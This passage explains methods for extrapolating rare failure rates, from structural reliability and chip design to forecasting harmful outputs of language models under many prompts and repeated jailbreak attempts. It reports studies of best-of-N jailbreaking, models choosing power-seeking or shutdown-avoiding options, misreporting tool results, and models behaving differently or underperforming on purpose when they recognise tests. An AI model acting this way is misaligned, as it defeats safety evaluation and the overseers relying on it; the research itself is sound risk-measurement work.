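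*Asymptotic sampling*, which Bucher published in 2009, leaves the margin alone and increases the random variation instead. The engineer divides every standard deviation by a factor f below 1, and converts each measured failure probability P into a *reliability index* β. This is the number of standard deviations beyond which a normal distribution has a probability of P. If the variation is normal and the boundary between safe and failing structures is flat, β is exactly proportional to f. To allow for other boundaries, the engineer fits

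β/f = A + B f^C

and reads off β = A + B at f = 1. Bucher's original version has C fixed at −2.

Qin, Nishijima and Faber (2012), in *Extrapolation Method for System Reliability Assessment*, tested both formulas, and one of their own, on nine problems with known answers. They measured failure probabilities between 1% and 0.1%, and forecast probabilities from about 3 in 100,000 down to 2 in a billion. Each measurement used a million samples, so almost all of the error came from the shape of the curve. Four of the nine cases show the range of results:

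| Test case | True probability | Enhanced Monte Carlo ÷ truth | Asymptotic sampling ÷ truth | Qin and colleagues' formula ÷ truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength and load with uniform distributions | 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 271 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Three parts that must all fail | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.5 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Bundle of six wires | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.89 |
| Truss with spare members | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

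Enhanced Monte Carlo and asymptotic sampling were each accurate to within a factor of two in seven of the nine cases, which is impressive for extrapolations of two to six orders of magnitude. But each was also badly wrong at least once, and asymptotic sampling estimated one failure to be 50 times rarer than it was.

The forecast that was 271 times too high came from a fit that looked excellent. Strength varied uniformly between 0.999 and 1.999 and load between 0 and 1, so the structure could fail only when strength was very close to its minimum and load very close to its maximum. The exact failure probability was (1 − 0.999λ)²/2, which drops almost to zero just before λ = 1. An exponential formula cannot reproduce such an abrupt drop, but the measured points still lay on a straight line on the plot that engineers use to check the formula, so looking at the plot would not have revealed the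 problem.

Qin and colleagues' own formula was within 17% of the true value in every test. They derived it from the mathematics of normally distributed variables, as a product of normal tail probabilities and a slowly varying correction. This is good evidence that using theory to choose a curve can work better than fitting one by eye, although they tested their own method on problems whose random variables they knew exactly.

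Independent tests have given worse results. *A benchmark study on intelligent sampling techniques in Monte Carlo simulation* (dos Santos and Beck, 2014) forecast the failure probability of a truss from 3,700 samples. Two billion direct simulations had put the true value at 1.1 in 10,000. Enhanced Monte Carlo gave 6.2 in 10,000, more than five times too high, although its estimated scatter was only 17%. A likely reason is that the study fitted the formula to values of λ from 0.4 upwards, while the formula is justified only as λ approaches 1. Asymptotic sampling gave 24 in 10,000, but with a scatter of 129%, so sampling error may explain much of the difference from the true value.

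Very long extrapolations can become meaningless. *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Extremely Rare Accidents* (2018) compares a forecast from extrapolating the reliability index with one from a different method. The extrapolated index was 13.4, while the other result corresponds to an index of about 9.5. That gap amounts to twenty orders of magnitude in probability, 1.7 × 10⁻⁴¹ versus 1.7 × 10⁻²¹.

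### Chips with exaggerated variation

Chip designers use a close relative of asymptotic sampling. A memory chip contains millions of nearly identical cells, so each cell must fail extremely rarely. In *scaled-sigma sampling*, designers multiply the random variation of every component by a factor s above 1, simulate the circuit, and fit

ln P(s) = α + β ln s − γ/s².

Here β is a fitted constant, and the real chip has s = 1. This formula is the large-deviation law with s² as the noise strength, γ as the barrier, and the other two terms as the logarithm of the prefactor.

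A simple example shows how accurate the formula can be. Suppose a cell fails when a normally distributed quantity is more than five standard deviations above its mean. At s = 1, this happens 2.9 times in 10 million. At s = 2, 2.5 and 3, the failure rates are 0.62%, 2.3% and 4.8%. The curve through these three exact values gives 2.5 in 10 million at s = 1, which is 12% too low after an extrapolation of more than four orders of magnitude. Without the β ln s term, a line through the values at s = 2 and s = 2.5 gives 1.2 in 10 million, less than half the true rate.

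The formula does well here because the variation really is normal and the cell can fail in only one way.

### Quantum codes and the failure spectrum

Quantum computers store information in unreliable components, so designers spread each reliable bit over many of them. A program called a decoder works out which errors to undo. The designers want failure rates as low as one in a trillion, which are too low to measure by counting failures. Beverland and colleagues at IBM split the problem into a part they can calculate exactly and a part they have to measure.

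Suppose a circuit has N places where a fault can occur, each with probability q. The probability of exactly w faults follows from the binomial distribution. The unknown part is the *failure spectrum* f(w), the fraction of fault sets of size w that defeat the decoder. The total failure rate is

P(q) = Σ f(w) × [N!/(w!(N − w)!)] q^w (1 − q)^(N − w).

A tester can measure f(w) directly for large w by inserting w random faults and running the decoder. Only the values at small w require extrapolation. Once the tester has f(w) for every w, the formula gives the failure rate for every q.

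For the shape of f(w), Beverland and colleagues started from a simple model in which the decoder fails whenever the faults include one of the smallest harmful combinations. If these contain w₀ faults, f(w) grows roughly as w to the power w₀. Real codes deviate from this, so a more flexible version leaves the power free:

f(w) = A[1 − exp(−(f₀/A)(w/w₀)^γ)].

Here f₀ is the fraction that fails at w₀, and A is the level at which the decoder does no better than guessing. A five-constant version lets the power change gradually from one value at small w to another at large w. It matched the measured failure rates of all the systems studied, whereas the version with the power fixed at w₀ was far off for some.

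They also compared this method with a rival formula that fits the failure rate itself as a power of the physical error rate multiplied by a smooth correction. Both curves describe the same code and agree where direct counting is practical. The published constants put them within about 15% of each other at a physical error rate of one in 1,000, but at one in 10,000 the rival's forecast is about seven times lower.

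One of Beverland and colleagues' data sets allows a harsher test. A circuit that measures a stored quantity can fail by corrupting the memory or by giving a wrong reading. With 80 faults, 0.33% of trials failed, and with 100 faults, 5.1% did. Someone testing a language model might measure rates like these. A power law through the two points predicts that about 4 trials in a trillion will fail with 15 faults. Beverland and colleagues ran 103 million trials with 15 faults and observed 75 failures, a rate about 200,000 times higher. The total failure rate rises much more steeply near 100 faults, where corrupted memory overtakes wrong readings as the main kind of failure, than at lower numbers of faults. The five-constant curve fitted these data far better than the simpler curves did, but only because the data included measurements on both sides of this change.

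### What narrows the range

In the worked example, a theory that fixed c at 1 would narrow the range from a factor of almost 40,000 to the original 6.6. A theory that showed only that the curve could not flatten, so that c was at least 1, would lower the upper limit from 9 in 10,000 to about 1 in 10,000, though the forecast could still be far too high. The theory has to apply to the actual control parameter and to the whole range up to the target, since scaling exponents can change with distance from a threshold, and a good fit to the measured points cannot establish that it does.

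Without such a theory, the tester can make one measurement closer to the target. At x = 0.7, the three curves in the table predict 27, 10 and 3 failures in 10,000 answers. A sample of 20,000 answers would contain about 55, 21 or 6 failures, which is enough to tell the curves apart. If the tester finds 21, the 95% range with c free shrinks to about 1 to 10 in 100,000.

The extra measurement takes 20,000 answers, five times as many as the original four measurements combined. Using those answers on the old settings instead would leave a range of about a factor of seven in each direction, rather than just over three. The tester would also still have to rely on the formula from x = 0.5 to x = 1.

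## Forecasting from ordinary prompts to the worst prompts

A tester who blends two models or raises the temperature has to assume that the altered model fails in the same way as the released one. The tester can instead leave the model unchanged and extrapolate from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. Some of a thousand test prompts are more likely than others to elicit the harmful answer. If the highest few of these elicitation probabilities follow a mathematical law, the tester can use it to estimate the probability for the worst prompt among the millions or billions that users will send.

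The average failure rate on ordinary prompts is a poor starting point for such a forecast, because a few rare prompts can cause most of the failures. In this invented example, users send three types of prompt:

| Type of prompt | Share of prompts | Elicitation probability | Failures per billion answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 1 in 10 million | 99 |
| Risky | 0.99% | 1 in 100,000 | 99 |
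| Dangerous | 0.01% | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |

One prompt in ten thousand is dangerous, and these prompts cause 83% of the failures. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing none of them. In that case, even a tester who knew the exact elicitation probability of every prompt in the test would typically put the failure rate at about a sixth of its true value.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues define three measures for a deployment that receives n prompts. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them. It matters most when someone can send the same prompt again and again. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. The *aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each prompt once:

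aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

Among 100,000 prompts of the kinds in the table, about ten are dangerous, so the worst-query risk is almost certainly 1%. The behaviour frequency is one in 10,000 for a threshold of 0.1%, and zero for a threshold of 50%. The aggregate risk is about 11%. A company worried about a single catastrophic answer needs the aggregate risk, and a company that wants to find and block prompts that fail reliably needs the behaviour frequency.

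### A straight line through the highest scores

All three measures depend on prompts too rare to appear in the test. To reach them, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score is −2.63 for a probability of one in a million, −1.53 for 1% and 0.37 for 50%. It has no upper limit, so extending a line through the scores cannot give a probability above 100%.

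The next step is to rank the test prompts by score. Let S(ψ) be the share of all prompts with a score above ψ. In a test of m prompts, the i-th highest score gives an estimate of the point where S is i/(m + 1). Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line by ordinary least squares:

ln S = b − cψ.

Setting S to 1/n gives the score that one prompt in n exceeds, ψ = (ln n + b)/c. In terms of the corresponding elicitation probability pₙ, this is a power law:

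−ln pₙ = A n^(−1/c), where A = exp(−b/c).

Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and the top 0.1% have at least one in 10,000. At these thresholds, −ln p is 13.8 and 9.2, so making the top fraction ten times smaller multiplies −ln p by two thirds. If that ratio holds, two more such steps give 9.2 × (2/3)² ≈ 4.1, so the top 0.001% of prompts should have elicitation probabilities of at least exp(−4.1), or about 0.017. Extending a straight line through ln p instead would multiply the probability by 100 at each step and forecast certain failure.

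The same power law gives the behaviour frequency. Here pₙ reaches 50% when n is about 2.4 billion, so about one prompt in 2.4 billion should fail at least half the time. To estimate the aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment by drawing prompts at random ranks. They use the measured probabilities for ranks the test covers and the fitted line for rarer prompts.

### Why the tail might be straight

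The justification comes from *extreme value theory*, which studies the largest of many random draws. Its central theorem is that if the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles down as the number of draws grows, it must approach one of three forms. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, arises when the tail of the original distribution falls off roughly exponentially. For a Gumbel distribution with location μ and scale β,

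S(ψ) = 1 − exp(−ε), where ε = exp(−(ψ − μ)/β).

When scores are high, ε is small and 1 − exp(−ε) is almost equal to ε, so ln S is approximately a straight line with slope −1/β.

Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel form by analogy with training, which makes it a reasonable guess rather than a derived result. As developers train a language model with more computing power, its average prediction error, measured as −ln p of the correct text, falls as a power of the computing power. Drawing more prompts and keeping the worst is also a kind of search, so −ln p of the harmful answer may fall as a power of the number of prompts.

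The theorem also doesn't guarantee that ln S stays straight over a long extrapolation. Normally distributed scores satisfy its conditions for the Gumbel form, but their ln S keeps curving downwards and looks straight only over short stretches. If the scores in the worked example were normal, the top 0.001% of prompts would start at an elicitation probability of 0.7%, not the forecast 1.7%. The forecast would be modestly too high, which is the safer direction, but the error grows with the length of the extrapolation. If the tail curved upwards instead, the forecast would be too low.

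### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main tests, Jones and colleagues chose ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful information. They tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, along with their base models, and measured how likely each was to reply with one fixed harmful sentence. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, however small. Anthropic has since replaced these models several times, so the results are useful mainly as a test of the method.

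The test sets held 100 to 1,000 prompts. The simulated deployments held 10,000 to 90,000 prompts for worst-query risk and 10,000 to 500,000 for aggregate risk. For comparison, Jones and colleagues also fitted a normal distribution to all the scores in each test set. This is a *log-normal* model, because it makes −ln p log-normally distributed. The table gives the mean error of each method in orders of magnitude:

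| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Aggregate risk, fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Behaviour frequency, one key word of the sentence | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.0 | 4.1 |

A mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger test sets were more accurate, and 86% of those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

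The line through the highest scores underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%.

A fixed sentence is a narrow definition of harm, because the same instructions worded differently do not count. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts, and checked whether each answer contained the key word. Their forecasts of the worst-query risk had a mean error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst prompt in deployment would be no worse than the worst in the test. This is encouraging, but the problem was easier, because the largest simulated deployment had only 10,000 prompts and elicitation probabilities had to be around 1% or higher to show up in 100 answers.

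Later methods could make sampling more efficient. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes estimating the probability of any harmful answer to a prompt with importance sampling, then using the estimates in this kind of forecast. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests the same use for its own estimates.

The experiments on misaligned choices used ordinary instructions instead of attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to set up a model for a particular job, such as sales or medical advice. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The line through the highest scores predicted the highest probability of a misaligned choice with a mean error of 0.05, compared with 0.12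 for the log-normal fit. When no test prompt had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 for the line and 0.18 for the log-normal fit. For averages over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

### Why typical prompts are a poor guide

The log-normal fit uses all the data and the line uses only the ten highest scores, but the extra data make the forecast worse. Nearly all the prompts in a test are typical, so they set the fit's mean and standard deviation, and the shape of the normal curve then determines the tail.

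The log-normal fit can greatly underestimate the risk from the worst prompts if a small group of prompts is much more vulnerable than the rest. Suppose typical scores are normally distributed with a mean of −3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, but one prompt in a thousand belongs to a group with a mean of −2 and the same standard deviation. This group raises the overall mean by only 0.0015 and the overall standard deviation from 0.2 to 0.206. Using the overall mean and standard deviation, the log-normal fit predicts that one prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above about one in a million. The true threshold is about one in a hundred.

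The experiments on behaviour frequency show the same weakness. When Jones and colleagues increased the test set from 100 prompts to 1,000, the mean error of the log-normal fit rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, while that of the line fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.76. The extra prompts improved the estimate of the middle of the distribution but could not correct the log-normal fit's wrong assumption about the tail.

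So the highest scores in the test can predict the rare failures, which the failure rate on common prompts does not, but only if the test includes the kind of prompt that causes them. In the example with the hidden group, a test of 1,000 prompts contains no vulnerable prompt 37% of the time. The ten highest scores then all come from typical prompts, and a line through them gives a forecast of about two in a million, hardly better than the log-normal fit.

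### What the ten highest scores can miss

Ten points leave the slope of the line very uncertain. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the best possible estimate of c from ten scores has a standard error of about a third of c. In the worked example, changing the rise in the score per tenfold increase in prompts by a third in either direction moves the forecast from 1.7% to 0.5% or 4.4%. Jones and colleagues found that averaging the forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the error for behaviour frequency, but a tester with that many prompts could instead use them all in one larger test.

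Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, split the error into three parts. The first is noise, which has the same distribution for every model once they allow for the spread of the model's highest scores. This noise tends to make the forecast too high. The top score in a test is usually rarer than its rank implies, so scores appear to rise faster with the number of prompts than they really do. For a deployment ten times the size of the test, the noise has the same average effect as forecasting for about 2.2 times too many prompts. This helps explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

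Curvature of the tail is the second part, and it can push the forecast either way. The third arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test lacks, and it always pushes the forecast down. If this kind makes up a share s of all prompts, the chance that it is absent from a test of m prompts but present among n in deployment is

(1 − s)^m × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

This is 90% for the dangerous prompts in the first table, with m = 1,000 and n = 100,000. With a billion prompts in deployment, any kind of prompt that makes up between about one in a thousand and one in a billion of them could cause such a surprise.

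Schwarzer and Niekum looked for these errors using real prompts marked as toxic in the public WildChat collection. They scored each prompt by the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word, and tested eleven open-weight models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For every model, the typical forecast from only 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size with the largest error for each model, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. This error showed no clear trend with model size.

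The first word of an answer is a crude measure of harm, and 44 prompts is a small sample. But larger tests did not produce a dependable safety margin either. With a similar score for one of these models, forecasts from 1,000 test prompts were too low on average, while those from 5,000 or 25,000 were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum found that forecasts from 5,000 prompts to 50,000 were too high for four of five scores, including the length and toxicity of answers. They suspect that some of these scores have a ceiling, which the straight line does not account for.

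To fix this, they change the model instead of the forecast, fine-tuning it on many sets of prompts to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a small model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about sixtyfold and made the worst leaks far less likely. On toxic prompts, an earlier attempt left some models unable to answer ordinary prompts, but a gentler version improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets. The training prompts must cover the rare failures, so the method is more useful for repeatedly forecasting a known danger than for forecasting an unknown one.

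### When users send different prompts

Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment prompts from the same distribution. In practice, a company writes its tests before release, and users send whatever they like afterward. Schwarzer and Niekum show that two sets of prompts can look almost identical by common statistical measures but differ enormously in the tail. Adding two extremely dangerous prompts per million hardly changes these measures, but it gives a deployment of a million prompts an 86% chance of including at least one.

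If a tester has reason to believe that prompts above any high score are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, they can allow for the mismatch by making the forecast for ten times as many prompts. In the worked example, this raises the result from 1.7% to 6.5%. However, any particular limit is hard to justify.

Williams and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much real traffic shifts. They regenerated the last answers in real ChatGPT conversations. To isolate the effect of the prompts, they had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the time of GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4's own release period, in the same test environment. If that environment had matched live use perfectly, the largest error in any of 20 categories of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Ordinary changes in what people type therefore mattered less than flaws in the simulation.

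This is good evidence for reusing recent conversations, at least between similar models released a few months apart. The mean error was 2.44-fold with WildChat conversations, which date from 2023 and 2024, and 1.75-fold with recent traffic.

The forecasts as a whole were useful but uneven. According to OpenAI, the median error was 1.5-fold. These are four of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers:

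| Behaviour | Rate with GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

All five errors larger than twofold were underestimates, including the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. By the statistical score that Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2. But they were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold.

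OpenAI also tests new models on difficult conversations, in which earlier models misbehaved, but the results were a poor guide to ordinary use. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, while the difficult conversations correctly predicted only 7. A model's failure rate on a few prompts known to cause trouble can evidently fall while its rate across all traffic rises.

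These comparisons do not test the assumption for the rarest failures, where tail forecasts need it most. The simulation cannot measure failures rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) also point out this loss of resolution in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be detected, because an auditor must first notice it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would catch anything that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for chance and for up to ten new kinds of misbehaviour, they could rule out only those more common than about one in 35,000. If a shift in traffic made one-in-a-billion prompts a hundred times as common, these comparisons would not show it.

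### When the model recognises the test

A model can respond differently to identical requests if something in the test reveals that it is a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell evaluations from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It recognised most of the traditional evaluations from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

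The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Aranguri and Bloom in which explicit reasoning about being tested made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. It also cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that such reasoning had little effect on open-weight models.

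The disagreement may arise partly because the effect depends on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it reasoned that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that someone was testing its limits. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), telling models about an evaluation made them less likely to distort information or take risky paths, but slightly more likely to underperform on purpose. Such underperformance could cause a test of dangerous abilities to understate what a model can do.

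Checking whether the model mentions the test is not enough. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes a study in which training models on documents about how evaluations work made them score as safer, although the models never mentioned being tested.

An error that leaves the line straight is dangerous for a tail forecast because the fit does not reveal it. Suppose the model recognises that it is being tested, and this doubles −ln p for every prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of failing in real use then appears to have a chance of one in 10,000. All the scores fall by the same amount, ln 2, so the ten highest still lie on a line with the same slope, and testing more prompts would give the same line. In the worked example, the forecast for the top 0.001% of prompts would still be 1.7%, but the true value would be 13%.

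Using real conversations removes most of the cues that a model is being evaluated. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated deployment conversations as evaluations, almost the same share as for real ones. A developer could score such conversations instead of invented prompts and fit the line to the highest scores. But they would all come from people using earlier models, so they would not include requests that only a new ability makes worthwhile, or attacks that people devise after studying the new model.

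## Forecasting over repeated attempts

Testers can extend a forecast to untested prompts by fitting a line through the highest scores. An attacker can also send the same request many times, and a model that has refused it 900 times may comply on the next attempt. A tester who has sampled 100 answers per prompt may therefore want to know how many prompts would still be safe after 10,000. Repeated attempts also provide the clearest measured case of a scaling law changing its form in language models, although researchers disagree about the cause.

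### From one prompt to many

Let p be the probability that one attempt at a request produces the harmful answer. If attempts are independent, the chance that all k answers are safe is

(1 − p)^k ≈ exp(−pk).

If each independent attempt has a probability p = 1% of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99.996% after 1,000. When pk is small, where k is the number of attempts, this chance grows roughly in proportion to k. For example, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring at least once in 1,000 attempts.

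If the attacker repeats an unchanged prompt, p is that prompt's elicitation probability. If the attacker makes a new random change to the wording each time, p is the average elicitation probability over all such changes, and the formula still holds. The formula does not hold with this average for 100 answers to a single changed version, because they all depend on how effective that version is.

A prompt "breaks" when it first produces a harmful answer. The share of prompts still unbroken after k attempts is

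Q(k) = E[(1 − p)^k],

averaged over the prompts. By then, most prompts with p well above 1/k have broken, and most with p well below 1/k have not. Q(k) is therefore close to the share of prompts with p below 1/k. Suppose the share of prompts with p below a small value x is cx^v, where c and v are constants. The average is then

Q(k) ≈ c Γ(v + 1) k^−v.

The gamma function factor Γ(v + 1) lies between 0.88 and 1 when v is between 0 and 1. If v is 0.5, multiplying the number of attempts by 100 divides the number of unbroken prompts by 10. Each prompt's chance of remaining unbroken falls exponentially with the number of attempts, but the average across prompts falls only as a power law, because the prompts that remain are increasingly hard to break.

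### How researchers found and explained the power law

Brown and colleagues reported the power law in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), after giving language models many attempts at mathematics and programming problems. The same pattern soon appeared in experiments on *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to give answers that its safety training should prevent. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent 159 harmful requests to several models up to 10,000 times each, with small random changes to the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once without changes, but with 78% within 10,000 altered attempts. GPT-4o complied with 89% within the same number of altered attempts. When Hughes and colleagues repeated an altered request that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time.

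"Best-of-N Jailbreaking" fitted the law −ln(success rate) = ak^−b, where the success rate is the share of requests that have broken after k attempts. Once most requests have broken, −ln(success rate) is nearly equal to the unbroken share, so the unbroken share follows nearly the same power law. Using the first 1,000 attempts, the paper forecast the success rate after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. That is a good result for a roughly tenfold extrapolation. But the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that broke most often, and GPT-4o's curve bent slightly below the straight line on a logarithmic plot.

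In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the power law by how p varies across requests. They confirmed on the same data that the curve for each request falls exponentially. They also proved that, under mild conditions, the average across requests follows a power law with exponent b only if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1).

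One model in the data, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law, because its unbroken share fell faster than any power of k. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that every request to this model had broken within the permitted number of attempts, so there was no group of nearly unbreakable requests to slow the fall. They also analyzed a case where p never falls below a minimum a and its density is proportional to 1/p. The unbroken share is then proportional to (1 − a)^k/k for large k, which is a power law multiplied by an exponential.

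### Forecasts from a hundred attempts

Putting each prompt's observed failure rate into the formula (1 − p)^k, the obvious way to forecast Q(k), does not work because it implies that a prompt with no failures in 100 attempts will never produce one.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead assume that p follows a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters. They fit it to the number of failures for each prompt, including the zeros. One of the parameters, α, sets the exponent of the power law, and the forecast for N attempts from n measured ones is

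Q(N) ≈ Q(n) × (n/N)^α.

If 20% of prompts are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 10% should be unbroken after 1,000.

They tested this with three kinds of attack, two models and two automated graders. When they used 100 attempts to forecast the success rate after 1,000, the mean error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. They can also rearrange the formula to forecast how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In three cases, attacks succeeded on 95% of requests after 484, 320 and 223 attempts, and the forecasts from 200 attempts were 466, 382 and 197, respectively.

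A small error in percentage points can be a large relative error in the unbroken share. In one of the twelve combinations, the forecast success rate was 99.71% and the true rate was 99.97%. These differ by only 0.26 points, but the forecast unbroken share of 0.29% was almost ten times the true share of 0.03%. Nine of the twelve forecast success rates were too low, as one would expect if the unbroken share falls faster than a power law.

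Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, also fit a beta distribution and explain why fitting a straight line to a logarithmic plot works badly. The points on the plot are not independent, since the success rates for 50 and 100 attempts come from the same answers. They also differ in precision, and the power law may not yet hold at small k. Some of the straight lines forecast success rates above 100%.

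They also change which prompt the tester samples next, always choosing the one with the fewest failures so far. For a simpler estimator, they show that the best number of answers for a prompt is proportional to √(p(1 − p)^(2k−1)), where p is the prompt's failure rate and k is the number of attempts in the forecast. This is highest at p = 1/(2k). A forecast for 1,000 attempts therefore benefits most from sampling prompts that fail about once in 2,000 answers, and more answers to a prompt that fails half the time barely improve it.

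Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasting methods against 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics, programming and jailbreaking, and their own method was the most accurate overall. But 10,000 answers are too few to measure rates much below one in 10,000, and they acknowledge that AI companies need forecasts for k several orders of magnitude higher. They also assume that attempts are independent, so their forecasts don't cover attackers who learn from each refusal.

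The beta distribution can fail too. In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), one attack broke some requests on nearly every try, while many others never broke in 100 attempts. No single beta distribution fitted both groups, so the researchers added a group of requests with p exactly zero. The forecast share of unbroken requests then levels off at the size of this group. A model that samples from all possible tokens gives every answer some probability, so the zero stands for rates too low to measure.

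A power law overestimates the attacker's success when a group of prompts almost never fails. Suppose 5% of prompts fail once in a million answers, and the share of the other prompts that remain unbroken (have not yet failed) after k attempts is k^−0.5. A power law fitted to the unbroken share of all prompts at 10 and 100 attempts predicts that 2.5% will be unbroken after 10,000 attempts, but the true share is 5.9%.

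### When even the safest prompts keep some risk

The curve bends the other way if no prompt is nearly unbreakable. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, propose one law for both situations:

Q(k) ≈ C k^−v exp(−mk).

Here m measures the risk of failure for the safest prompts. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, m is zero, which leaves a pure power law. If even the safest prompts fail once in 1,000 answers, m is about 0.001, and the exponential eventually dominates.

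The derivation needs only the upper edge of the distribution of safety across prompts. Let s = 1 − p be the chance that a single answer is safe, and let exp(−m) be the highest value that s approaches for any prompt. Halder and colleagues assume that the share of prompts with s within a small fraction ε of this maximum is cε^v. The unbroken share is the average of s^k, which they split into two factors:

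E[s^k] = exp(−mk) × E[(s/exp(−m))^k].

A prompt that falls short of the maximum by a fraction ε contributes (1 − ε)^k ≈ exp(−kε) to the second factor. Only prompts within about 1/k of the maximum contribute much, and they make up about ck^−v of all prompts. The exact average is c Γ(v + 1) k^−v, so C = c Γ(v + 1). When m = 0, this is the earlier result.

To test the law, they sent harmful requests to instruction-trained Llama and OLMo models, with and without added text that automated attacks generated to weaken refusals. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, graded the answers. The data followed a power law without the added text, but success rose faster when it was included, as the exponential factor predicts. The abstract of *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports the same main trends for models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, two attack methods and two sets of requests,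 and calls the behaviour "qualitatively consistent" with the theory.

The change did not occur in every model. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed clearly from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model that Halder and colleagues call GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to one. They conclude that the form of the law depends on how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training.

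This reading is plausible, but a power law over the measured range does not show that m is zero. If v is 0.5 and no bend is visible by 100 attempts, m could still be several times 0.001. A stronger attack or more attempts might reveal the same exponential in the stronger model.

### What the spin-glass model adds

Halder and colleagues also use a physical model to explain why the edge of the distribution moves. A *spin glass* is a magnet whose atoms interact with random strengths, so it has many low-energy arrangements. In their model, each answer is a string of +1s and −1s, the prompt sets the random interactions, and low-energy strings are more likely. These strings form clusters, and Halder and colleagues label some of the most probable clusters unsafe.

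Adversarial text acts like a magnetic field that pulls answers towards the unsafe clusters. When the text is short, the field is weak and some prompts stay almost perfectly safe, so m stays at zero. Long text creates a strong field, which gives even the safest prompts some chance of an unsafe answer, so m becomes positive.

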